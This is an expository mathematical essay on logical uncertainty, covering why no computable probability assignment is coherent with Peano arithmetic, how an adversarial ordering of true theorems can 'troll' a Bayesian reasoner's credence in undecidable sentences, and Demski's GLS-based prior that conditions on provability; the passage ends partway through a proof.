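# Probabilities of undecidable sentences in bounded reasoners that learn from proofs

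## Why a computable reasoner cannot give every theorem probability one

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical statements that comes from limited computation, even when no fact about the outside world is missing. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. The digit is fixed, but nobody has the resources to compute it, so a sensible person gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. Researchers are looking for rules a computer program could use to assign such probabilities and revise them as it learns of new proofs.

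A long enough computation would determine the digit of π, but some sentences can never be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms. Suppose one program prints the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, one after another without end. A second program, the reasoner, reads the printout and must at every moment state a probability for the sentence "PA is consistent". Neither that sentence nor its negation will ever be printed, but each new theorem may change the probability the reasoner states.

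### Theorems, refutable sentences and undecidable sentences

PA has seven basic axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every formula, by which the formula holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A machine can check whether a sequence is a proof. A *theorem* is a sentence that has a proof, such as 1 + 1 = 2. A sentence is *refutable* if its negation is a theorem, as with 1 + 1 = 3. An *undecidable* sentence is neither a theorem nor refutable.

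Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, guarantees that every consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic has undecidable sentences. Gödel's second theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. For PA, consistency amounts to the sentence in the example, "no number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1". Showing that PA does not refute this sentence either requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, which few mathematicians doubt, that PA proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a mechanically checkable property".

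Undecidability is relative to a theory. The consistency of PA is undecidable in PA, but ordinary set theory proves it. We can also add it to PA as an axiom, but each theory enlarged this way has undecidable sentences of its own.

Listing a set is easier than deciding membership in it. A machine can list the theorems of PA by going through all finite sequences of formulas, checking whether each is a proof, and printing the last line of those that are. It can list the refutable sentences in the same way. But no machine can list the undecidable sentences, as *The probability of a computable output from a random oracle* (2016) mentions in passing. If one could, every sentence would appear on one of the three lists, and a machine could decide whether a sentence is a theorem by waiting to see which list it appeared on, which no machine can do. The reasoner therefore has no general way to tell that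 a sentence is undecidable, and however long it has searched without finding a proof or refutation, the search may still find one.

### Probabilities over sentences

A probability assignment gives every sentence in the language of PA a number between 0 and 1. It is *computable* if some algorithm takes any sentence and any error tolerance and returns a rational number within that tolerance of the sentence's probability. The definition allows for error because a probability may be a real number that no finite output can represent exactly.

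*Propositional coherence* means obeying the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not" while treating quantified statements as unanalysed units. A probability assignment can be computable and propositionally coherent without containing any arithmetic. For example, one such assignment treats every equation and every quantified sentence as a separate fair coin toss, and computes the probabilities of compound sentences by truth table. "A or not A" then gets probability 1 for every A, but 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 1 = 3 each get probability 1/2. Even "for all x, x = x" and "for all y, y = y" have separate coins, although they differ only in a letter.

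An assignment of probabilities is *PA-coherent* if it is propositionally coherent and gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA. The two quantified sentences then both have probability 1, and any two sentences that PA proves equivalent have equal probabilities. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes such an assignment as the state of knowledge that a reasoner could reach by thinking forever. By a 1964 result of Haim Gaifman, every PA-coherent assignment corresponds to a weighted mixture of the complete consistent extensions of PA, which are the ways to mark every sentence true or false without contradicting PA. For example, the sentence stating that PA is consistent has probability 0.9 if the extensions that contain it have 0.9 of the total weight. Every extension contains all the theorems of PA, so theorems always have probability 1.

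### Conditioning in odds form

The standard way to learn a piece of evidence e is to condition on it, replacing the old probability of x by P(x | e) = P(x and e) / P(e). The rule is easier to follow in terms of odds, where the odds of x are P(x) / P(not x):

new odds of x = old odds of x × P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

The last factor, P(e | x) / P(e | not x), is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of e if x is true divided by the probability of e if x is false.

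In the comments under Yuan's post, the philosopher of mathematics David Corfield gives an example that can be restated in odds. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone without its tip, and is 50% confident in it. A friend points out that at height zero the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula was certain to pass this check. Corfield puts the probability that the formula is wrong and passes anyway at 0.1, so a wrong formula had a 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 chance of passing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.2 = 5. Learning this mathematical fact alone, which was already true, moves the odds from 1:1 to 5:1 and raises the person's confidence to about 83%.

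Learning a theorem can change the probability of an undecidable sentence in the same way. Suppose the reasoner gives the consistency of PA probability 1/2, and gives a sentence t probability 0.4 assuming PA is consistent and 0.8 assuming it is not. If it then learns that t is a theorem of PA, the likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the probability of consistency drops to 1/3. Since t follows from the axioms of PA alone, it holds under either assumption, and the probability changes only because the reasoner had not yet worked out that t follows from them.

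Conditioning on e requires P(e) to be above zero, because the formula divides by P(e). An assignment that gives no theorem of PA probability zero is called *weakly non-dogmatic*, and it can be conditioned on any theorem. The coin-tossing assignment is weakly non-dogmatic because every theorem of a consistent theory is true on at least one row of its truth table. A PA-coherent assignment is also weakly non-dogmatic, but it already gives every theorem probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the printout changes no probabilities.

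### Why PA-coherence is not computable

Two sets are *recursively inseparable* when no algorithm that always halts can answer yes on all of one and no on all of the other, whatever it answers outside both sets. The theorems and the refutable sentences of PA are recursively inseparable. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites a 1958 paper by the logician Raymond Smullyan for this result. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (Cheng, 2022) gives a stronger version. If two listable sets do not overlap, and one contains all the theorems and the other all the refutable sentences, an algorithm can compute a sentence that lies in neither.

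The explanation starts with a problem about programs that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named the consistent guessing problem. The task is to find an algorithm that takes any program and outputs "true" or "false", matching the program's own output whenever the program returns one of the two. If the program runs forever, either answer is acceptable. If an algorithm G solved this problem, we could write a program D that obtains a copy of its own code, runs G on it, and returns the opposite of G's answer. D would halt because G does, and G's answer for D would be wrong, so no such algorithm can exist.

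Suppose that an algorithm S separated the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences. If a computation finishes, PA can prove its result by spelling out the steps. So "program M returns true" is a theorem when M returns true, and refutable when M returns false. Running S on that sentence would solve the consistent guessing problem, which no algorithm can do, so S does not exist. The separation is impossible even though it requires less than solving the halting problem. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that access to a solution to the guessing problem would not be enough to tell which programs halt.

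Suppose P is computable and PA-coherent. Then every theorem has probability 1, and every refutable sentence r has probability 0, because P(r) + P(not r) = 1 and "not r" is a theorem. Consider an algorithm that computes a sentence's probability to within 1/4 and answers yes if the result exceeds 1/2. It answers yes on every theorem, where the result is at least 3/4, and no on every refutable sentence, where the result is at most 1/4. On undecidable sentences, either answer is acceptable. The algorithm computes only one approximation because, if a probability is exactly 1/2, ever finer approximations may never show whether it is above 1/2. It therefore always halts and separates the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible because the two sets are computably inseparable. So no computable assignment is PA-coherent.

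The same test, with a finer tolerance, also rules out a computable assignment that gives every theorem at least 0.6 and every refutable sentence at most 0.4. Every computable, propositionally coherent assignment therefore gives some theorems a probability below 0.6, and the same holds for 0.51 or any other number above one half. For each such bound there are infinitely many of these theorems, since a program could correct a finite number of exceptions. Imamura shows that systems allowed to answer "abstain" as well as yes or no still cannot answer correctly on every theorem and every refutable sentence. The obstacle disappears for weak enough theories. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, has an algorithm that decides every sentence, so a computable assignment can give all its theorems probability 1.

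Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, give another proof of this impossibility. They show that one could use a PA-coherent assignment to compute a complete consistent extension of PA. The algorithm goes through the sentences in order and keeps either each sentence or its negation, so that the choices so far have positive joint probability. It can confirm that a probability is positive but cannot always confirm that it is zero, so it checks both options in parallel and keeps the first one it confirms to have positive probability. Since PA has no computable complete consistent extension, no PA-coherent assignment is computable.

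They also show that there are PA-coherent assignments that are not computable but that an algorithm can approximate. For each sentence, the algorithm produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the right probability, but nobody can tell at any stage how far off the current guess is. Mercier and colleagues find this unsatisfying for reasoners with finite time, and ask for a computable function that in some sense learns logic.

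A computable reasoner cannot start by giving every theorem probability one, so it has to learn theorems from a growing list. Conditioning on the first n theorems in the list gives a new assignment that is also computable, so it too cannot give every theorem probability one. However long the list grows, the reasoner still gives infinitely many theorems a probability near one half or lower.

### Convergence, bounds and proof order

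A theorem's probability becomes 1 when the theorem appears on the printout, and stays at 1. An undecidable sentence never appears there, so it is unclear whether its probability converges, meaning that it eventually stays as close as one likes to some fixed value. If the probability that PA is consistent doesn't converge, the reasoner has no long-run opinion on the matter, only the opinion it holds at a given line.

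It also matters whether the probability that PA is consistent stays away from 0 and 1. If it converged to 0, the reasoner would approach certainty that PA is inconsistent, even though no theorem of PA refutes its consistency. If the reasoner later adopted the consistency of PA as a new axiom, it would have to condition on a sentence it considered almost impossible, and conditioning is undefined when the probability is exactly 0. Logical inductors, which set probabilities like prices in a market, avoid this problem by using a different rule from conditioning.

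Finally, the answers may depend on *proof order*, the sequence in which the theorems arrive. Order does not matter for a finite batch once the whole batch is in, because conditioning on A and then B gives the same result as conditioning on B and then A. But the list of theorems is infinite. Write T_n for the conjunction of its first n theorems. P(T_n) can only fall as n grows, and for a computable, propositionally coherent assignment it must fall to 0. Suppose it converged to some c above 0. Pick n large enough that P(T_n) is below 4c/3. Given T_n, every theorem would have probability above 3/4 and every refutable sentence below 1/4, so the one-half test would again separate them, which is impossible. The probability of x given *all* the theorems therefore has the form 0/0. The ratio P(x and T_n) / P(T_n) may or may not have a limit, and a different order of theorems may change that limit.

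The probabilities of undecidable sentences matter because the reasoner cannot tell in general which sentences are undecidable. A rule that lets their probabilities fluctuate can also let the probability of a decidable sentence fluctuate until its proof arrives. There is no computable bound on how long that takes. If one could compute how far down the list of theorems a sentence or its negation must appear, if either appears at all, one could decide whether the sentence is a theorem by reading that far. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly criticise methods that guarantee good behaviour only in the limit, because such a method may give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds the proof. When the theorem states the output of a long computation, those probabilities are useless, because the reasoner needed a good estimate before running the computation.

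## How true theorems can drive a probability toward zero or one

The order in which a reasoner sees theorems can move its probability for an undecidable sentence almost anywhere. Abram Demski, a researcher on logical uncertainty, gives the argument for this in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) and credits it mainly to Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*. The argument also inspired Demski's own theorem about reasoners that condition on the fact that a sentence is provable.

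Garrabrant's argument concerns reasoners that condition on the theorems themselves. It assumes that the reasoner's prior, the probability assignment it starts from, is computable, propositionally coherent and weakly non-dogmatic. If such a reasoner gives a sentence x a probability strictly between 0 and 1, someone who chooses which theorems it sees can bring that probability as close to 0 or to 1 as they like.

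Demski calls a person who does this a troll, and a reasoner vulnerable to it *trollable*. In his later post *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), he writes that the troll can push beliefs up or down "arbitrarily many times, despite only saying true things". The troll shows the reasoner only theorems of PA, and the reasoner conditions on them correctly. A PA-coherent reasoner would be immune, but no computable reasoner is PA-coherent, and the troll exploits the theorems that the reasoner has not yet recognised.

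### An implausible consequence

Demski compares the troll's method to how the Banach-Tarski paradox can weaken someone's belief in the axiom of choice. The axiom says that for any collection of non-empty sets, one can choose one member from each. Together with the other usual axioms of set theory, it implies that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each as large as the original. Someone who finds the axiom plausible but the doubling absurd can believe that the axiom is true and the doubling impossible until they see the proof. The proof rules out that combination, so they have less reason to believe the axiom.

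Garrabrant's argument has the same form, except that the consequence the reasoner doubts is a theorem of PA. The reasoner doubts it only because it has not yet found or seen a proof.

### Finding a theorem the reasoner doubts

To lower the probability of x, the troll needs a theorem y that the reasoner would doubt if it assumed x. More exactly, P(y | x) should be at most 1/2.

Such a theorem exists because the theorems and the refutable sentences of PA are recursively inseparable. The probabilities P(y | x), with x fixed and y ranging over all sentences, form another computable and propositionally coherent assignment. If it gave every theorem a probability above 1/2, checking whether P(y | x) is above 1/2 would separate the two sets, as in the proof that no computable assignment is PA-coherent. So some theorem y has P(y | x) at most 1/2. (The check assumes that an algorithm can compare a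 probability with 1/2 exactly, which is not always possible, but a small change to the argument fixes this.)

Demski mentions having heard of a related result called "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell". It concerns log loss, a scoring rule under which a forecaster who gave probability p to something that happens loses −log p points. If a reasoner forecasts each theorem just before reading it, its total loss over the first n theorems is −log P(T_n), where T_n is their conjunction. Since P(T_n) falls to 0, the total loss grows without limit.

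### Halving and doubling the odds

Once the troll has found y, it shows the reasoner the sentence "x implies y". This is a theorem of PA, because y is a theorem and anything implies a theorem.

In the odds formula, the effect of this evidence depends on how probable "x implies y" is if x is true and if x is false. If x is true, the implication holds exactly when y does, so its probability is P(y | x). If x is false, the implication holds automatically, so its probability is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore just P(y | x), and

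new odds of x = old odds of x × P(y | x).

Conditioning removes the cases in which x is true and y is false. Since P(y | x) is at most 1/2, these cases made up at least half of the probability of x. Conditioning removes none of the cases in which x is false, so the odds of x fall by at least half.

To raise the probability of x, the troll uses a refutable sentence c such that P(c | not x) is at least 1/2. The same lemma, applied to "not x", gives a theorem whose probability given "not x" is at most 1/2, and c is its negation. The troll then shows the reasoner "c implies x", which is a theorem because PA refutes c and a false premise implies anything. This implication is certain if x is true, but if x is false it holds only when c is also false, which has probability at most 1/2. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 2, so the odds of x at least double.

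Both steps depend on the reasoner conditioning only on the last line of a proof. The simplest proof of "x implies y" proves y first and then adds x as an unused premise. A reasoner that conditioned on every line would learn y before reaching the implication. It would already be certain of "x implies y", so conditioning on that line would not change its probability for x.

### Ten steps down and ten steps up

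Let x be "PA is consistent", which starts at probability 1/2, or odds of 1:1, under the coin-tossing assignment. For the theorems y, the troll can use the ten true sums from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 10 = 11. The reasoner gives each sum probability 1/2, independently of x and of the other sums.

The troll first shows the reasoner the theorem "if PA is consistent, then 1 + 1 = 2". Let x be the sentence "PA is consistent". Before seeing the theorem, the reasoner gave probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of x true or false with "1 + 1 = 2" true or false. The theorem rules out the combination in which x is true and "1 + 1 = 2" is false. x is true in one of the remaining three, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The next theorem, "if PA is consistent, then 1 + 2 = 3", halves the odds of x again and lowers its probability to 1/5. After n such theorems, the odds are 1:2^n and the probability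 is 1/(2^n + 1), so ten theorems lower it to 1/1025, just under 0.1%.

To undo this, the troll uses ten false sums, starting with 1 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 4. It proves "if 1 + 1 = 3, then PA is consistent", then does the same with the other nine. Each theorem doubles the odds that PA is consistent, so after ten of them the probability is exactly 1/2 again.

| Theorems shown so far | Odds that PA is consistent | Probability |
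|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1 | 1/2 |
| 1 of the form "x implies y" | 1:2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1:4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1:32 | 1/33 |
| 10 | 1:1024 | 1/1025 |
| The same 10, then 5 of the form "c implies x" | 1:32 | 1/33 |
| The same 10, then 10 of the form "c implies x" | 1:1 | 1/2 |

None of the twenty theorems has anything to do with the consistency of PA, since each is true only because of the sum it contains. If the reasoner had read the ten true sums after the first ten implications, its probability for x would also have returned to 1/2. The troll lowered the probability by showing the implications and withholding the sums.

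A more confident prior only increases the number of steps the troll needs. If the reasoner initially assigned probability 0.999 to the consistency of PA, twenty implications of the first kind would lower that probability below 0.001.

### Repeating the steps

The troll can keep going only if the reasoner's assignment still meets the assumptions after each step. After the reasoner conditions on a theorem t, the new assignment is computable, because P(s | t) is a quotient of two computable probabilities and P(t) is above zero. It is propositionally coherent, because conditioning preserves the laws of probability. It is also weakly non-dogmatic, because for any theorem s, "s and t" is a theorem too, so P(s and t) is above zero, and so is P(s | t). The troll can therefore look for a new y or c relative to the new assignment and repeat the step.

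Alternately lowering and raising the probability of x also requires that it never reach exactly 0 or 1. Weak non-dogmatism does not guarantee this. For example, a prior might give positive probability to 1 + 1 = 2, but only in cases where x is false. Learning "x implies 1 + 1 = 2" would then take the probability of x to exactly 0, and no later conditioning could raise it.

In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016), a follow-up to his first post, Demski assumes that a probability is zero only when coherence requires it. The coin-tossing assignment meets this condition because it gives positive probability to every sentence that is true on some row of its truth table. With such a prior, an undecidable x keeps a probability strictly between 0 and 1 whichever theorems the reasoner reads. PA disproves neither x nor "not x", so each is compatible with any finite collection of theorems.

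### Priors known only approximately

The proof that a suitable y exists requires comparing P(y | x) with 1/2, which an algorithm cannot always do exactly. Demski's post does not address this. The following repair is derived here and is not a published result.

P(y | x) is P(x and y) divided by P(x), and P(x) is a fixed number above zero, so a program can compute a rational number q(y) within 1/12 of P(y | x). Because q(y) is rational, the program can always determine whether it is above 1/2.

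The test "is q(y) above 1/2?" always gives an answer, so it cannot be right about every theorem and every refutable sentence. It must make at least one of two kinds of mistake:

- Some theorem y has q(y) at most 1/2. Then P(y | x) is at most 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12.
- Some refutable sentence c has q(c) above 1/2. Then P(c | x) is above 5/12, so the theorem "not c" has a probability below 7/12 given x.

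Either way, there is a theorem whose probability given x is at most 7/12, and the troll can multiply the odds of x by 7/12 or less. To find this theorem, the troll lists the theorems and refutable sentences of PA and runs the test on each until the test gives a wrong answer. This requires only a theorem prover and a copy of the reasoner's program. Thirteen such steps lower the odds more than ten halvings would, because (7/12)^13 is less than 1/1024. The same procedure applied to "not x" raises the odds of x.

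In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski points out that the troll only needs the product of the likelihood ratios to converge to zero, even if the individual ratios approach 1. For example, the product of the first n of the ratios 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. The ratios 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on approach 1 faster, and their product never falls below 1/2, so a troll limited to theorems with those ratios could at most halve the odds.

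Propositional coherence also allows a shortcut, again derived here. The probabilities conditional on x form a computable, propositionally coherent assignment, so P(T_n | x) falls to 0 just as P(T_n) does. For a large enough n, the single theorem "x implies T_n" will therefore bring the probability of x as low as the troll likes. The fall to 0 also confirms the original lemma, since P(T_n | x) must eventually drop below 1/2.

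### A list of theorems that prevents convergence

The troll does not have to leave out any theorems. Suppose x is undecidable and the prior assigns zero probability only where coherence requires it. The troll starts with a list of every theorem of PA. After the first theorem, it inserts enough implications to bring the probability of x below 1/10, and then enough to bring it above 9/10. After the second, it does the same with 1/100 and 99/100, and it continues with bounds ever closer to 0 and 1. Each stage takes finitely many steps, so the reasoner still reaches every theorem on the original list.

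The expanded list contains exactly the theorems of PA, yet the probability of x comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. So for every prior of this kind and every undecidable sentence, some order of the theorems keeps the reasoner's probability for that sentence from converging.

Demski notes that the troll can also make the reasoner's probability for a decidable sentence as wrong as it likes until the proof or refutation arrives. Suppose the 10^100th digit of π is not 7, and the coin-tossing reasoner gives probability 1/2 to its being 7. Twenty theorems of the form "if 1 + 1 = 3, then the digit is 7", each with a different false sum, raise the odds to more than a million to one in favour of 7.

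Demski worries more about the reasoner's own theorem prover than about a hostile outsider. The prover might produce theorems in a misleading order without anyone intending it.

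## Conditioning on the fact that a sentence is provable

A reasoner can also treat a proof of x as evidence about PA, by conditioning on the statement that x is provable in PA instead of on x itself. This statement, written □x, is itself a sentence of arithmetic, because it means that some number encodes a PA proof of x. Demski proposed this rule in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, which he wrote before his post on trolls. His reasons concern how a reasoner should regard its own future proofs.

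### Two ways of learning a theorem

In *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*, Demski describes a difficulty that he and Garrabrant kept running into when they designed priors that take a set of axioms and assign probabilities to the sentences those axioms leave undecided. They could update such a prior on the truth of x either by conditioning on x or by adding x to the axioms and rebuilding the prior. In all their proposals, the two methods gave different results.

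A small lottery, constructed here as an illustration, has the same mismatch. A hat holds five slips about two unrelated sentences x and y: x, not x, y, not y, and "x and y". A player draws slips at random, returning each to the hat, and keeps every sentence consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the kept sentences end up implying it.

If x is an axiom from the start, the first slip to settle y is equally likely to be y, "x and y" or not y, so y has probability 2/3. Without the axiom, x and y both end up true in 7/15 of runs, and x is true with y false in 1/6 of runs, so conditioning on x gives y a probability of 14/19, or about 0.74. This is higher because the truth of x is evidence that the run began with "x and y", which also makes y true, while an axiom fixed in advance gives no evidence about the draws.

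If T is a finite set of axioms, defining the prior with axioms T as the axiom-free prior conditioned on T removes the mismatch. Demski thinks this misses the point. A computer can only approximate these priors, and it improves the approximation by finding proofs and adjusting to them. In the priors he and Garrabrant studied, that adjustment did not look like conditioning either.

Paul Christiano, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a related oddity that he calls the paradox of ignorance. It appears in his paper on assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updating them on observations, which MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced. Suppose every number has some property F, but PA cannot prove this. A machine can check whether any particular number has F, though larger numbers take longer. Two agents with the same prior and the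 same axioms consult the machine, and one of them has far more computing power.

The weaker agent has proved almost nothing, so it learns from each of the machine's answers. Suppose each case would independently hold with probability 0.9 if the general statement were false. Each confirmed case then multiplies the agent's odds on the general statement by 10/9, and a hundred cases multiply them by about 37,600. The stronger agent has already proved those hundred cases and assigns them probability 1, so the machine's answers don't change its odds. To learn anything from the machine, it must wait for the machine to finish much larger numbers.

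The stronger agent loses nothing if finding a proof of a case raises the probability of the general statement as much as watching the machine would have. An adjustment other than conditioning doesn't guarantee this. Demski calls the paradox far from a formal proof, and Christiano himself suggests several ways out, but Demski drew from it the requirement that a reasoner respond the same way to a proof from its own prover as to a proof from another computer running the same logic. He calls an update that meets this requirement "naturalistic".

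### Agreement between an earlier and a later self

Demski's other reason comes from decision theory. Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) discusses bets on mathematical facts, and Demski quotes a version about the millionth binary digit of π. A reliable predictor has computed the digit. If it is 0, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is 1, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been 0. The problem is whether the agent should pay after learning that the digit is 0.

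An agent that assigns probability 1/2 to each value of the digit expects to gain $4,950 from a policy of paying. An agent that has already computed the digit expects only to lose $100 by paying, so it refuses. The first agent therefore prefers not to learn the digit, and a program that learns theorems over time will reject its earlier plans.

Updateless decision theory resolves such conflicts by having the agent follow whichever policy looked best under its original probabilities. Demski accepts this for mathematical facts too, so he needs a prior that leaves much of mathematics uncertain. But most decisions involve no predictor that rewards behaviour in a case that turns out to be mathematically impossible. In those decisions, he wants the best policy under this prior for the case "x has been proved" to match what the agent's later, informed self would choose. He takes this to mean that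 the later self's probabilities should equal the earlier self's probabilities conditional on the evidence.

When a reasoner finds a proof of x, the evidence it gains is □x, the fact that x is provable. Demski argues that the reasoner's earlier self would rewrite a program hard-wired to condition on x, because it does not simply trust whatever its later self proves. It does not object to conditioning on □x. But for □x to replace x, the prior must satisfy P(x | □x) = 1 whenever x is a theorem. Otherwise the reasoner could see a proof of x and still doubt x.

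### Löb's theorem and the logic GLS

The simplest way to guarantee P(x | □x) = 1 is to give probability 1 to the implication □x → x, "if PA proves x, then x". Anyone who trusts PA accepts every such implication, but PA proves very few of them. By Löb's theorem (1955), PA proves □x → x only if it already proves x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the proof, which uses a self-referential sentence b:

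1. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence b that PA proves equivalent to □b → x.
2. PA can reason about its own proofs. If b is provable, then □b → x is provable. The provability of b is then also provable, so x is provable. PA therefore proves □b → □x.
3. Suppose PA also proves □x → x. Combined with step 2, this gives □b → x.
4. That sentence is equivalent to b, so PA proves b. PA can verify any proof it has, so it proves □b, and x follows from step 3.

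When x is a contradiction, written ⊥, the implication □⊥ → ⊥ states that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Logicians study statements about provability with modal logics, in which □ is an operator on formulas. The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, contains the tautologies, the principle □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and Löb's theorem in the form □(□A → A) → □A. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL contains exactly what PA can prove about its own provability in this language. A larger logic, GLS, adds every formula of the form □A → A. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) restates Solovay's other theorem, that GLS contains exactly the formulas that are true whichever sentences of arithmetic replace their letters.

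GLS is decidable. An algorithm can decide GL by searching finite trees of bounded depth for a counterexample, and *Semantical cut-elimination for the provability logic of true arithmetic* (2023) describes how GLS reduces to GL. Testing a formula requires the principle that GLS adds to GL only for the finitely many statements that appear inside boxes in that formula.

To apply GLS to arithmetic, Demski translates each sentence into modal logic. The translation keeps "and", "or", "not" and the provability predicate, and replaces everything else with letters, so "for all x, x = x" and "for all y, y = y" still become two unrelated letters. An assignment is *GLS-coherent* if it is propositionally coherent and gives probability 1 to every sentence whose translation is a theorem of GLS. Because GLS is decidable, the argument that rules out a computable PA-coherent assignment does not rule out a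 computable GLS-coherent one.

### Building the prior

Demski's construction resembles the lottery with x and y, but it draws from all sentences of arithmetic. Let the sampling weight μ be a computable probability distribution that gives every sentence a positive probability. The process repeatedly draws sentences according to μ and keeps each one that is GLS-consistent with those already kept, meaning that GLS does not refute them taken together. P(x) is the probability that the process eventually keeps x.

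To compute P(x), a program follows the tree of possible draws and ends a branch once it has kept x or not x. At least one of the two is always consistent with the sentences kept so far, because if GLS refuted both, those sentences would already be inconsistent. If m is the smaller of μ(x) and μ(not x), each draw therefore settles x with probability at least m, and the chance that x is still unsettled after n draws is at most (1 − m)^n. The program picks n large enough to make this chance negligible, and ignores sentences so rare that they will almost certainly not come up in n draws.

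This prior gives probability 0 to any sentence that GLS refutes and probability at least μ(s) to any other sentence s, since the process may draw s first. So P(s) is zero exactly when GLS refutes s, which an algorithm can check. If t is a theorem of PA, then □t is true. GLS refutes no true sentence, so P(□t) is above zero and the reasoner can condition on □t.

It now follows that P(x | □x) = 1, as Demski wanted. If the kept sentences include □x, they cannot include not x, because GLS proves □x → x. The process eventually keeps x or not x, so it must keep x.

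For a numerical example, made up here, suppose the hat holds only six slips, with equal weight: x, not x, □x, not □x, □(not x), and not □(not x). Following the draws gives these chances:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| PA proves x, and x is true | 5/16 |
| x is true but undecidable | 3/16 |
| x is false and undecidable | 3/16 |
| PA refutes x, and x is false | 5/16 |

The probability of x is 1/2, as under the coin-tossing assignment. The probability that PA proves x is 5/16, and conditioning on □x leaves only the first row.

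Demski states the general property for a partition of truth, his term for a finite set of sentences of which exactly one is true. For example, PA proves that the 10^100th digit of π has exactly one of ten values. Once the reasoner conditions on the fact that PA proves this, its probabilities for the ten values sum to 1.

One of the post's two reasons for using GLS instead of GL is mistaken. Demski writes that GL obeys necessitation, which he takes to mean that anything true is provable, so a GL-consistent sampler would treat every sentence as provable or refutable. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, necessitation allows one to infer □A from A only when A is a theorem of GL, proved without assumptions, and GL does not prove "□p or □(not p)". A GL-based sampler could therefore keep both x and "PA does not prove x".

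His other reason is sound. GL does not refute the combination of □x with not x, so a reasoner with a GL-based prior could see a proof of x and still doubt x. GLS rules this out but has to give up necessitation. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* gives the standard example, in which GLS proves □⊥ → ⊥, but □(□⊥ → ⊥) is equivalent to □⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent. Because GLS lacks necessitation, Löb's theorem causes no problem here. The reasoner trusts PA's proofs, but the box still refers to proofs in PA, so the prior does not imply that PA can prove its own trustworthiness.

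Demski acknowledged that he had not shown that the probabilities converge as proofs arrive. He also noted that the reasoner learns nothing from a long, failed search for a proof, although such a failure should make it less likely that the sentence is a theorem. He sketched a version that tracks proofs up to a given length, but did not show that it would remain computable.

### The reasoner is still trollable

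Demski's post on trolls gave a mostly negative answer to the question about convergence. The troll now shows the reasoner that theorems are provable, and the reasoner conditions on □t for each theorem t. The attack uses the sentence ◊x, which is short for "not □(not x)" and means "x is not refutable in PA".

As with the simpler reasoner, the troll picks a theorem y and shows that x → y is provable. If PA refutes x, then it proves x → y for every y, so this evidence was certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore the probability of the evidence in the other case:

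new odds of ◊x = old odds of ◊x × P(□(x → y) | ◊x).

The troll needs a theorem y that makes the last factor at most 1/2. Demski looks for one using the lemma that if P(◊x) > 0, some theorem y has P(◊y | ◊x) ≤ 1/2. This would be enough, because if PA proves x → y and does not refute x, it cannot refute y either, so P(□(x → y) | ◊x) ≤ P(◊y | ◊x).

His proof of the lemma uses recursive inseparability to show that checking whether P(◊y | ◊x) is above 1/2 cannot separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. So either some theorem fails the check, as required, or some refutable sentence c passes it. In the second case, he argues that the theorem "not c" fails the check. Since P(◊c | ◊x) is above 1/2, the probability of □(not c) given ◊x is below 1/2. He concludes that ◊(not c) is no more probable than □(not c). But in GLS a provable sentence is always irrefutable, so □(not c) implies ◊(not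 c), which makes ◊(not c) at least as probable as □(not c).

The lemma is false. A counterexample is a reasoner that is 90% sure PA proves only what GL alone proves and, in that case, treats the letters as fair coin tosses. It spreads the remaining 10% using Demski's prior. The mixture is computable, GLS-coherent and weakly non-dogmatic. GL refutes no theorem of PA, so this reasoner gives every theorem at least a 90% chance of being irrefutable. If GL does not refute x either, P(◊y | ◊x) is at least 0.9 for every theorem y.

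Theorem 1, the result that Demski wanted the lemma for, is still true. The following proof is derived here and is not a published result. If PA proved both x → y and x → not y, it would refute x. Given ◊x, at most one of the two is provable, so

P(□(x → y) | ◊x) + P(□(x → not y) | ◊x) ≤ 1.

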